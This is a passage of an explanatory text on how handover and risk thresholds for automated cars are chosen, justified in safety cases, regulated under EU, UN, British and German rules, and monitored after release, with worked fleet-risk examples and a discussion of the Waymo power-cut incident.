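The total also does not account for crashes that share a cause. At the middle threshold, an average of 200 crashes follow misses in every 100 million hours. If the crashes are independent, the number in any such period will usually be within about 30 of that average. If they instead come from an average of four fog banks, each causing 50 crashes, the average is still 200, but about one period in twenty will have 400 or more. A hospital or rescue service would also find 50 crashes in one morning much harder to handle than 50 spread over a year.

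### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Requests for help can pile up in the same way. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over, but they can send remote staff a request to confirm a decision, much like a handover request.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its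 service and told the cars to pull over and park.

Requests for help can quickly outpace the operators who answer them. If 1,000 robotaxis each ask for help once every two hours, and ten operators each answer one request a minute, the operators receive 500 requests an hour and can answer 600. If a power cut then makes each moving car ask three times an hour, about 300 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. Each car applies the same threshold as before, but a needless request now does far more harm because it delays every car behind it. In the cost formula, *F* rises with the number of other cars asking, so the threshold should rise too.

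Waymo's remedy should reduce the number of confirmation requests. The company said it had set up the checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and was adapting them to its present size. It began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests mean shorter queues, but also fewer human checks on crossings. Waymo gives no figures for the number of requests, the delays or the risk of an unchecked crossing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shorter queues justify the reduction in checks. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures with the city and update its training for first responders.

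Safety researchers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman want regulators to attach extra conditions to permits once a fleet passes a certain size, according to the Reuters report *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Koopman pointed out that an earthquake would have been worse than the outage. Their proposal makes sense when risk is added up over a fleet, because testing one car cannot reveal a queue that forms when many cars are operating.

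### Four standards for acceptable risk

Regulators and engineers use several standards to judge whether a risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that these standards take different forms, such as deaths per year, severe accidents per year or a general improvement on the present, so they are hard to compare with the risk that remains in a particular system.

They can also give different answers. For the three thresholds above, suppose that human drivers on the same roads have 800 crashes and 10 deaths per 100 million hours, and that a typical owner uses the automation for 300 hours a year.

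| Standard | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more deaths than existing transport (10) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Fewer crashes than human drivers (800) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Annual risk of death for the owner at most 1 in 100,000 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The standard in the first row requires a new technology to be no more dangerous than existing transport. It is easy to explain, but it allows the new technology to be as dangerous as the old one even when making it safer would cost little.

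In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the standard of a positive balance of risk, which requires an improvement on human drivers. The low threshold fails this standard if we compare crashes but meets it if we compare deaths, so the standard is incomplete until someone decides how many minor crashes count as much as one death. Under this standard, automation can also kill people who would otherwise have lived. If it saves ten people and kills four others, the balance is still positive.

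The cap on individual risk in the third row protects people from bearing too much risk for the benefit of others. If all the victims are owners, an owner's annual risk of death is about 7 in a million at the low threshold, 12 in a million at the middle one and 120 in a million at the high one. Someone who drives for a living and uses the automation for 1,500 hours a year would exceed the cap even at the low threshold. But the cap does not depend on fleet size. The middle threshold results in about 12 deaths a year with a million cars and about 120 with ten million, while each owner's risk stays the same.

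The fourth standard, common in British safety law, is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The high threshold clearly fails, since the middle one saves 36 lives for 450,000 extra handovers. Moving from the middle to the low threshold saves another 1.7 lives, but adds 9.5 million handovers and 770 crashes, most of them minor. If each needless handover costs the driver €1 in time and annoyance, that is €5.6 million per life, not counting the crashes. The company must also consider alternatives to moving the threshold. If an affordable radar would halve the misses without more false alarms, none of the three thresholds meets the standard without it.

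These figures cover only crashes connected with handovers, but the standard applies to crashes from all causes. At the middle threshold, handovers alone would use up 41% of an allowance of ten deaths.

### The European Union's indicative figure

The allowance of ten deaths in the table has a counterpart in European law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. It defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account any available accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the art.

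A footnote in the regulation says that an aggregate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or ten deaths per 100 million hours, "could be considered" for bringing such systems to market. The figure is indicative and based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, with changes that include the safety duties manufacturers must pass on to their suppliers.

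The regulation covers vehicles that need no driver, and those that also have a manual mode may switch modes only when stationary, so the figure does not apply directly to handovers on a motorway. The figure is still the clearest public statement in Europe of how many deaths an automated vehicle might cause and still be approved.

An hourly limit is also more lenient for slow vehicles. At an average of 50 km/h, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is two deaths per billion kilometres. At 25 km/h it is four, so the limit allows the slower vehicle twice as many deaths on the same journeys.

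A Europe-wide average may be a poor comparison for a particular service. The European Transport Safety Council argued in its comments on the draft that criteria should use recent accident data for the specific area and service. It warned against judging automated valet parking by decades-old national averages for other kinds of vehicle. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, calculated more specific reference levels from national accident records, with separate figures for urban buses and coaches outside the Paris region.

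### How safe people want automated cars to be

Most people want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, questioned about 550 people in South Korea and 500 in China. Half rated the risks of ordinary cars and the other half rated those of self-driving cars, at frequencies such as one death a year per 10,000 people. The researchers worked out how rare a death had to be for a given share of people to accept it, then compared the two groups. On average, respondents wanted self-driving cars to be about four to five times as safe as ordinary cars. For crashes that only damaged property, the ratio was 3.5.

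In the example above, only the low threshold makes the car at least four times as safe as human drivers, which means at most 2.5 deaths per 100 million hours. None of the three thresholds makes it five times as safe.

The ratio is more useful than the absolute figures behind it. Half of the Korean respondents would accept no more than 1 death a year per 100,000 people from ordinary cars, but the country's actual rate was eight times as high. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the accepted one. A regulator who applied these answers literally would have to ban driving, but people who get into a car every day evidently tolerate more risk than they say is acceptable.

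Respondents in American surveys also demand a high level of safety, perhaps because they are confident in their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as she did. People who thought more highly of their own driving wanted the car to be safer. The question did not let respondents rate themselves as worse than average, but a second survey did, and self-confident drivers were again more demanding.

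High safety standards can lead to more deaths if they delay cars that are already somewhat safer than human drivers. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by RAND, a research institute, that introducing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting until they are nearly perfect. That estimate depends on the cars improving faster once they are in use, and on people being willing to ride in them. Liu and colleagues worry that crashes in the early years would discourage people from riding in them.

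For some people, no crash rate would be low enough. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes an American poll in which 32% said they would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. In all these surveys, people said how they would like to travel or what risk they would accept, but nobody was asked to choose between a missed handover and a hundred needless ones. The surveys can therefore help set the limit on total risk, but not the threshold.

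### A limit on the risk of each manoeuvre

A fleet-wide limit is not enough to decide whether a car may overtake a cyclist at a given moment. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) proposes a maximum acceptable risk for each planned path. The software generates many paths and, for each one, calculates the risk to every road user by multiplying the chance of a collision by the expected harm, which is scored from 0 to 1. It then discards the paths that exceed the limit. If overtaking is too risky, the car stays behind the cyclist. If every path exceeds the limit, the software chooses among them by risk alone, ignoring comfort and speed. With a limit of zero, the car would hardly ever be able to move.

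The harm model accounts for how unevenly a collision affects the people involved. Each party's change of speed depends on the other's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The model also uses a separate injury curve for people who are not in a car.

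To choose among the remaining paths, the algorithm weighs four principles: keep the average risk low, keep the differences between people small, avoid the greatest possible harm, and give less weight to the risk of those who caused the danger. Suppose one path has a risk of 0.001 for the car's occupant and 0.009 for a cyclist, and another has 0.006 for each. The first path has a lower average risk, but the second divides the risk equally. If the algorithm gives equal weight to these two principles alone, the car takes the second path, which increases the total risk but lowers the cyclist's risk.

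*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) makes a first attempt to derive a limit on acceptable risk by comparing automated cars with other ways of travelling and considering the psychology of risk acceptance. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, lower limits reduced the risk of the chosen paths.

However, limiting the risk of each manoeuvre does not limit the total risk. If a car makes 100 manoeuvres an hour, each with the maximum allowed risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk is 1 in 1,000 per hour. If the harm were death, that would be 10,000 times the EU's indicative figure. Most manoeuvres are far safer than the limit, but engineers still need the fleet calculation to check that the total risk is acceptable.

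### Who bears the risk, and who gets the blame

Pedestrians and other drivers share the risk from a threshold but do not agree to it, and they cannot switch the system off or choose a more cautious model. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that designers now mainly decide the balance between safety, speed and ethics, and argues that the vehicle's decisions should account for how the risk looks to each road user. The EU regulation requires, as a minimum, that protecting people outside the vehicle not rank below protecting those inside.

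A handover request also changes who is in control when something goes wrong. In the fleet example, a manufacturer that is liable only for crashes in automated mode would be responsible for 20 crashes at the low threshold, 200 at the middle one and 2,000 at the high one. The low threshold would save it the most money, even though it causes four times as many crashes in total as the middle one. At the low threshold, another 1,010 crashes would happen to drivers who had just taken over, mostly without need. Customers' annoyance would restrain the manufacturer somewhat, but it doesn't reflect the interests of pedestrians.

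The public may not correct for this. Bonnefon lists among his work a related study titled *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. If people assign blame this way, they will fault a driver who takes over clumsily after a late and confusing request.

British and German law assign responsibility for the driving differently. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. When the car requests a handover, the immunity lasts until the person takes control or a transition period runs out. The company behind the system is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives itself. In June 2025, the government announced pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the whole Act into force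 in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private drivers cannot yet rely on the immunity.

German law has covered handovers since 2017. The person who switches on the automation is still legally the driver. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals her to, or when it is obvious that the automation can no longer handle the situation. The law sets no fixed time for this. A 2021 law on driverless vehicles assigns supervision to a technical supervisor outside the car, who can approve manoeuvres or switch the system off.

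| | Great Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request | Driver generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving | Driver may look away but must stay ready |
| During the request | Immunity lasts until the transition period ends | Driver must take over without delay |
| Compensation for victims | Insurer pays if the car was driving itself; afterwards ordinary fault rules apply | The vehicle's keeper is liable in either mode, without proof of fault |

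An early, needless takeover request therefore has different effects in Germany and Britain. In Germany, the driver must act at once, but an injured pedestrian can claim from the keeper's insurer whether the driver or the system was in control. In Britain, the driver has a grace period, but if she takes over and then hits someone, the victim may have to prove that she was at fault. If a manufacturer lowers its threshold for these requests, more British victims may have to prove fault.

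### Who should choose the threshold

One argument for having a regulator set the threshold is that the public bears much of the risk. A regulator can take into account harm to pedestrians, queues when many cars request help at once, and crashes after a handover. But it does not know the details of each car's sensors. A 10% threshold that is sensible in a well-calibrated car may be reckless in an overconfident one, and the right value can change with every software update.

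Manufacturers have that knowledge and can act on it quickly, but they also profit from moving the threshold, as the liability example shows. Texas relies on them heavily. According to FOX 4's *Poll*, a law passed in 2025 requires automated vehicles to have state authorisation but lets companies self-certify that their vehicles can reach a safe stop after a failure.

Owners know things that the other two don't, such as how quickly they usually respond and how much they mind being interrupted. But they are poor judges of their own driving. An owner who believes she is far safer than average will want control more often than is good for anyone, and the people she endangers have no say in her choice.

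The regulator, manufacturer and owner can share the decision. Jamson and colleagues describe a scheme in which the regulator limits the range of the utility weights, the manufacturer sells the car with recommended settings, and the owner adjusts them within the range. Whoever changes the settings takes on more of the liability, particularly outside the legal limits. After a crash, investigators could simulate the settings in use and see whether they met the regulator's criteria. This would make responsibility easier to trace, provided the simulation is realistic and the criteria cover every crash that a setting contributes to, including those after a handover.

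How freely owners can safely adjust a threshold depends on which threshold it is. An earlier warning chime mostly affects the owner who chose it. But moving the handover threshold either way from the middle setting causes more crashes, so a regulator would need to limit how far owners can move it in both directions.

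## Justifying the values in a safety case and watching them on the road

Whoever chooses a threshold has to convince other people that it is safe. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many engineers also list defeaters, which are findings that would disprove one of the argument's claims or leave it without support.

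### Breaking down one claim

A safety case for a level 3 car is better if it limits the total harm from handovers, for example by claiming that crashes connected with them, including unnecessary handovers, stay below 300 per 100 million hours of automated driving. A claim that the car requests handovers "early enough" is weaker because nobody can test it until "enough" has a measure, and a car that requested a handover every minute would satisfy it.

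We assume the car uses the middle threshold from the fleet example in the previous section. In 100 million hours, it needs its driver 100,000 times but fails to request a handover on 1,000 of these occasions. It requests 599,000 handovers in total, of which 500,000 are unnecessary. The claim then depends on four other claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: the car requests 99% of the handovers it needs, at least 15 seconds before its limit | Recorded drives that the software has not learned from, sorted by weather and light | A condition inside the design domain, such as low sun, in which requests come later |
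| Driver: 96% take over within ten seconds, and at most 1 in 10,000 of them then crashes | Simulator and road trials with people who were reading or watching a film | A group, such as first-time users, with many more slow or clumsy takeovers |
| Fallback: at most 1 in 2,000 stops ends in a collision | Track tests and simulated faults | A fault that disables both the request and the stop |
| Residual risk: the crashes that remain add up to fewer than 300 | The sum of the other rows, later compared with crashes in the fleet | Crashes of a kind that none of the other rows covers |

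If a fifth of the misses end in a crash, they cause 200 crashes. The roughly 575,000 requests that drivers answer in time cause another 58, and the 24,000 stops cause 12. The total is 270, so the claim holds. If the car can only stop in its lane, where 1 stop in 500 ends in a collision, the total rises to about 305 and the claim fails, even with the same threshold.

The failures in different rows can also happen together, because fog can both delay the forecast and blind the sensors the car needs to pull over. If a tenth of the stops happen in fog and 1 in 100 of those ends in a collision, the total is 292, which leaves very little margin.

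Even a sound argument of this kind shows only that 25% is one acceptable threshold. A reviewer should also ask for the totals at 20% and 30%. If 20% gave 240 crashes, the manufacturer would have to explain why it chose 25%.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. Listing defeaters in advance makes this mistake less likely, especially if somebody outside the project has to look for them.

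### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in a vehicle's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and by its controllability, the share of people who could avoid the harm. These ratings determine the integrity level, from A to D, to which the company has to develop the parts involved, with D the strictest. For a hazard that could kill and can arise on almost any trip, the level is B if at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, C if 90% to 99% could, and D if fewer could.

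The time budget can therefore change the integrity level. Take a fault that forces the car to hand over, and count everyone who takes over within the time budget as able to avoid the harm. The log-normal takeover times used earlier, with a median of 3 seconds, give these results:

| Time budget | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 95.5% in time, level C | 88.7% in time, level D |
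| 10 s | 99.2% in time, level B | 95.7% in time, level C |

An engineer who underestimates how long the slowest drivers take to respond may give drivers too little time and also develop the part less strictly than the hazard requires. If the fault prevents the takeover request altogether, a driver who is reading gets no prompt to take over, and level D is hard to avoid.

Trials with few drivers cannot establish the higher ratings. The European code of practice for driver assistance systems (2009) accepts a trial in which all 20 drivers cope as evidence, with 95% confidence, that at least 85% of drivers would. By the same arithmetic, showing that at least 90% would cope requires 29 drivers without a failure, and showing 99% requires 299.

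ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, such as when a working camera cannot detect a trailer or a driver misunderstands what the system can do. It also covers badly chosen thresholds, because a car that requests handovers too late may be working as designed. Manufacturers define an acceptance criterion, which limits the remaining risk, and derive validation targets from it, such as a number of hours the car must drive without a certain event.

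The standard also requires them to consider foreseeable misuse. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, summarise its two types. Direct misuse can cause the system to behave hazardously, for instance when a driver overrates the automation and uses it in heavy rain. Indirect misuse makes a hazard harder to control or an accident more severe, for instance when a tired driver has stopped paying attention.

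UL 4600, an American standard whose main author is Philip Koopman, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists what a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but lets the manufacturer set the pass criteria. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that show whether a claim still holds. In the example, one indicator would be the share of drivers who need more than ten seconds, with a limit of 4%. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers levels 3 and 4 and combines functional safety, prevention of harm that occurs without a fault, and cybersecurity in one approach to design and testing. None of the four documents prescribes a handover threshold.

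### How a cut-off of 1.77 seconds changes the findings

Patel and Jung tested one kind of misuse, a late or clumsy takeover, in a fixed-base simulator with a gaming steering wheel. The simulated car changed lanes on a motorway, reached a stretch without lane markings and started to drift. It warned the driver after 6.04 seconds and requested a handover after 7.96 seconds. The driver failed if the car left its lane, which happened in 28 of 50 test cases (56%).

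They classed a takeover as late if it came more than 1.77 seconds after the request. That value comes from Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 study, which dealt with handovers in non-critical situations. The cut-off has no effect on the 44%, but it changes what appears to have caused the failures. The paper gives five of the cases in detail, listed here from the fastest takeover to the slowest:

| Takeover time | Car left its lane | With a cut-off of 1.77 s | With a cut-off of 3 s |
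|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 s | Yes | In time | In time |
| 2.27 s | No | Late | In time |
| 2.77 s | No | Late | In time |
| 3.12 s | Yes | Late | Late |
| 3.39 s | Yes | Late | Late |

Five takeovers are far too few to show whether lateness is dangerous, and the apparent answer changes with the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.77 seconds, two of the four late takeovers failed and so did the only prompt one, which makes lateness seem harmless or even helpful. With a cut-off of 3 seconds, both late takeovers failed but only one of the three prompt ones did, which makes lateness seem dangerous.

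The times suggest a better cut-off of somewhat less than three seconds after the request. A driver in this scenario evidently has to take over by then to have time to steer. In both of the slowest cases, the car left its lane 3.14 seconds after the request. One driver took control 0.02 seconds before that, and the other took control a quarter of a second after it. The fastest driver failed for a different reason. She or he turned the wheel by 32 degrees, at least twice as far as anyone else in the table, and left the lane 1.3 seconds later.

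The paper's breakdown of all 28 failures is hard to use because its labels contradict each other. Under those labels, only two late takeovers ended outside the lane, yet drivers misjudged the situation in eight of them. If the five counts are separate groups, they add up to 28, with 16 failures after takeovers within 1.77 seconds and 12 after later ones. Even then, determining the effect of lateness would require the same breakdown for the 22 successes.

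The 44% depends on a different choice, counting every lane departure as a hazard. On a quiet road, some of these drivers may have drifted briefly into an empty lane. If only departures towards another vehicle or the edge of the road counted, the share of drivers who kept control would probably be higher. With 50 cases, the figure is also uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Patel and Jung recommend varying the cut-off and checking the results on real roads. In a safety case, engineers should justify a cut-off before the trial, then report whether other plausible values would change the conclusion.

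### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving that rely heavily on safety cases. It voted on the same requirements under two treaties. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the participating parties to a 1958 agreement, more than half of its 62 members, voted unanimously for what is now UN Regulation 185. An approval in one of these countries will be valid in the others. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the matching Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text into national law, and must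 explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

Regulation 185 is expected to take effect around 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) issued the treaty notice on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force six months later unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. An official also told AFP, in a report carried by The Korea Herald, that it would take effect in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, about a month after the vote.

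The rules apply from level 3 upwards. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, which sets out who is responsible for safety and how the company handles risks throughout the driving system's life. They must also submit a safety case, test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report on its performance after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely on these duties more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Regulation 157, by contrast, gives exact times for some stages of a handover.

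The system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Under proposed guidance in a document from GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must explain how they apply this standard, but no method is presumed better than another. The choice of method can matter a good deal. At 130 km/h, a model driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 27 metres further before braking than one who reacts in 0.75 seconds, so the slower model is easier to beat. Comparing the system with a human driver also doesn't directly show when it should request a handover, since a human driver has nobody to hand over to. A manufacturer has to compare the results, counting crashes after a handover as well as those in automated mode.

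GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a late amendment to the text on the user's attention, which changed a gaze towards "a" driving-task-relevant area to a gaze towards "the" area. In guidance proposed alongside it, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, the area consists of several zones: the mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instruments. Depending on the system and the situation, the user may have to look at more than one. A driver who has to change lanes for roadworks might then need to check a mirror as well as the road ahead, whereas Regulation 157 accepts a single sign of attention. But in other situations a look at the instruments alone might be enough, which would show little about whether the driver had noticed the traffic.

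If nobody takes over, the car must bring itself into what the rules call a mitigated risk condition. A May 2026 proposal for the global technical regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, gives a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared for this, the same value that Regulation 157 sets as the normal limit. The proposal also specifies that images must cover the period from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If a crash happens ten seconds after a handover request, the images begin three seconds after the request, too late to show the driver's first reaction. Investigators would have to rely on other records, such as when the system was switched on and off.

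Manufacturers will probably have to work with unfinished guidance at first. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the accompanying document, which contains reporting templates and threshold definitions for critical occurrences, is due for possible adoption only in March 2027. Another GlobalAutoRegs entry records a request to authorise the drafting group to develop amendments to both regulations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

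China has its own standard, GB 44721:2026, which its representative described as based on the global draft with more detailed provisions. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a level 3 car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the person does not take over, and must be able to change lanes while doing so.

### How many hours a claim about a rate takes

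If failures happen independently at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. It therefore takes about 3/*r* hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*. That is three million hours for a rate of one per million hours, and 30 million for the European Union's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

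A hundred test cars, each driven 2,000 hours a year, would take 150 years to accumulate those 30 million hours, while a million customers who each use the automation for 300 hours a year would take about five weeks. The manufacturer can therefore get direct evidence on deaths only after selling the cars, so it must justify selling them with weaker evidence.

Each failure lengthens the required test, from 3/*r* hours with none to 4.7/*r* with one and 6.3/*r* with two. Even a car whose true failure rate is half of *r* has a 78% chance of at least one failure in the first 3/*r* hours. At a tenth of *r*, the chance is still 26%.

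For a handover threshold, the number of times the car needs its driver often matters more than the number of hours driven. To show that the car misses no more than 1% of the handovers it needs, engineers have to observe 299 of them without a miss. If the car needs its driver once in 1,000 hours, reaching that number takes 299,000 hours, or 18 months for the hundred test cars. A limit of 0.1% takes about 15 years. Somebody also has to identify every time the car needed its driver, including those it failed to detect, which requires better sensors or people to review the recordings.

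Engineers can shorten these periods by counting the hours driven with earlier versions of the software. But that assumes the new version is no worse in any respect that matters, and this assumption also needs evidence.

### Simulation and near-misses

A simulator can produce 299 approaches to roadworks in an afternoon, but only of the kinds its designers have thought of, and running it more times does not reveal how the car handles the others. If the car misses 0.5% of needed handovers in 10,000 simulated cases, the sampling error is only about 0.07 percentage points. But if 5% of real cases are of a kind that the simulation leaves out, such as temporary markings under wet leaves, and the car misses a fifth of those, the real miss rate is about 1.5%.

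The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible. One way is to repeat a sample of the simulated cases on a track and compare the results, especially near the threshold. If the simulated camera detects cones at 200 metres and the real one at 150, a car at 130 km/h has 1.4 seconds less to respond than the simulation suggests. These track tests only repeat situations that were already simulated, so engineers also need to check recordings from ordinary roads for kinds of situations the simulation lacks.

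Simulating the driver is harder still. People in a driving simulator know they cannot be hurt and that researchers are watching them, and most sessions are too short for them to get bored or to trust the car too much. These trials are more useful for comparing two handover designs than for establishing that 96% of customers will take over within ten seconds.

Near-misses on real roads are far more common than crashes. If there are 1,000 near-misses for every crash, a test that would take three million hours using crashes would take 3,000 hours using near-misses, provided the ratio stays the same. But changing a threshold can change that ratio. Suppose a lower threshold prevents most of the mild conflicts at roadworks that drivers could have handled, but none of the sudden ones. Near-misses might fall by half while the number of crashes stayed the same. Engineers would then have to establish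 the ratio again before using near-misses to judge the new threshold.

The definition of a near-miss is also a choice. A braking limit of 3 metres per second squared includes many cautious drivers who slow down after taking over, while a limit of 7 includes few cases of any kind. Comparing results at several limits helps here as well. If the new threshold looks safer at 3 but more dangerous at 7, the apparent gain is probably just a drop in harmless braking.

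### What to monitor after release

Once customers drive the cars, the manufacturer can check the claims against what happens on the road. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 300 automated hours a year would produce about 18,000 requests a year, or about 50 a day, at a rate of six per 1,000 hours.

The simplest measure, the handover rate, is easy to misread. A fall from six requests to four per 1,000 hours may mean that the forecast has improved and raises fewer false alarms, or that the car has begun to miss roadworks. To find out which, the manufacturer has to look for times when a car left its design domain without a request, because data on the requests alone don't include these misses.

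Late takeovers show whether the claim about drivers holds. In a month with 1,500 requests, a rate of 4% means 60 late takeovers, give or take about 15 by chance. If the true rate rises to 5%, the expected number is 75, which is too close to 60 to distinguish reliably. Over a year, the expected numbers are 720 and 900, a clear difference. Such a rise is plausible even if the car stays the same, because drivers who have used the system for months without trouble may watch the road less.

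Calibration can also drift, for instance when a road authority introduces a new kind of barrier. Of 400 forecasts between 20% and 30%, about 100 should come true. If more than 117 do, that would suggest the software now underestimates the danger and requests handovers later than intended. For roadworks, the car can often check the forecast after the driver has taken over, because its cameras still record whether the lane was closed.

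These checks also need thresholds, with the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms. If a company checks 20 measures every week and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, it will investigate one false alarm a week on average. If it requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm, it wastes less time but takes longer to notice a real problem.

Regulators will see only part of this information. The January 2026 draft required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. How the guidance defines these terms will therefore determine whether a regulator learns about, say, a driver who took over after 14 seconds without harm. One case means little, but a steady increase in such cases would be an early sign that the time budget is too short.

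### When an update moves a threshold

If an update lowers the handover threshold from 25% to 20%, the request will usually come earlier, which strengthens the claim about the forecast. But there will also be more needless handovers and more stops, and drivers may come to trust the requests less. The manufacturer therefore has to review all four claims from the example, even though the update changes only one number and seems to make the car more cautious.

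The reverse case is easier to overlook. If a new neural network is more confident than the old one, a score of 25% may correspond to a true probability of 40%, and the car will wait longer even though the threshold is the same. A company should therefore repeat its review whenever the relation between the score and the observed frequency changes, not only when the threshold does.

Before releasing an update, engineers can run recorded drives through the old and new software. Suppose the old software makes 60 takeover requests in 10,000 hours of recordings, and the new software makes 75, of which 58 are the same. The engineers have to examine by hand the two requests that disappeared and the 17 new ones. The comparison takes days rather than years, but it cannot show how drivers would respond to the new requests. A cautious company would therefore release the update to a small part of the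 fleet first and compare the takeovers there with those in the other cars.

Changes to warning thresholds, such as Tesla's in version 15, deserve the same review, although supervised systems fall outside the new UN rules.

### Waymo's release criteria and its critics

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe how a company can decide whether to release a new version of its driving software. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to hand over to, but they too depend on thresholds. The paper treats each release as a decision about the remaining risk and bases it on several criteria, including predicted collisions and tests of how well the car avoids them. Using several criteria is better than using a single total because a version with a low crash rate can still fail another criterion. The criteria are meant to suit other developers too, so the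 paper explains what to assess and leaves the numerical limits to each company. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to check by how much a particular release passed.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and William Widen argue that a safe vehicle must respect legal and ethical constraints as well as keep total risk acceptable. In the example above, the car with 270 crashes would meet its limit of 300 even if nearly all the victims were road workers, and even if each crash followed from a mistake that a court would find negligent in a human driver.

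Waymo's published crash data answer part of this objection. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so Waymo's cars are evidently not achieving their low total by endangering pedestrians. The data are much less informative about deaths. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over that distance. By the 3/*r* rule, Waymo's cars would need to travel about 250 million miles without a death to show that they do better than this average.

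Good average results also do not show that a company would have caught the next serious fault. Cruise had a safety organisation and had done a large amount of test driving before the San Francisco collision. Koopman proposes independent assessment. UL 4600 requires it, and the UN rules assign it to an approval authority or another designated assessor. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the United States still had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026, so federal law did not require manufacturers to show anyone a safety case.
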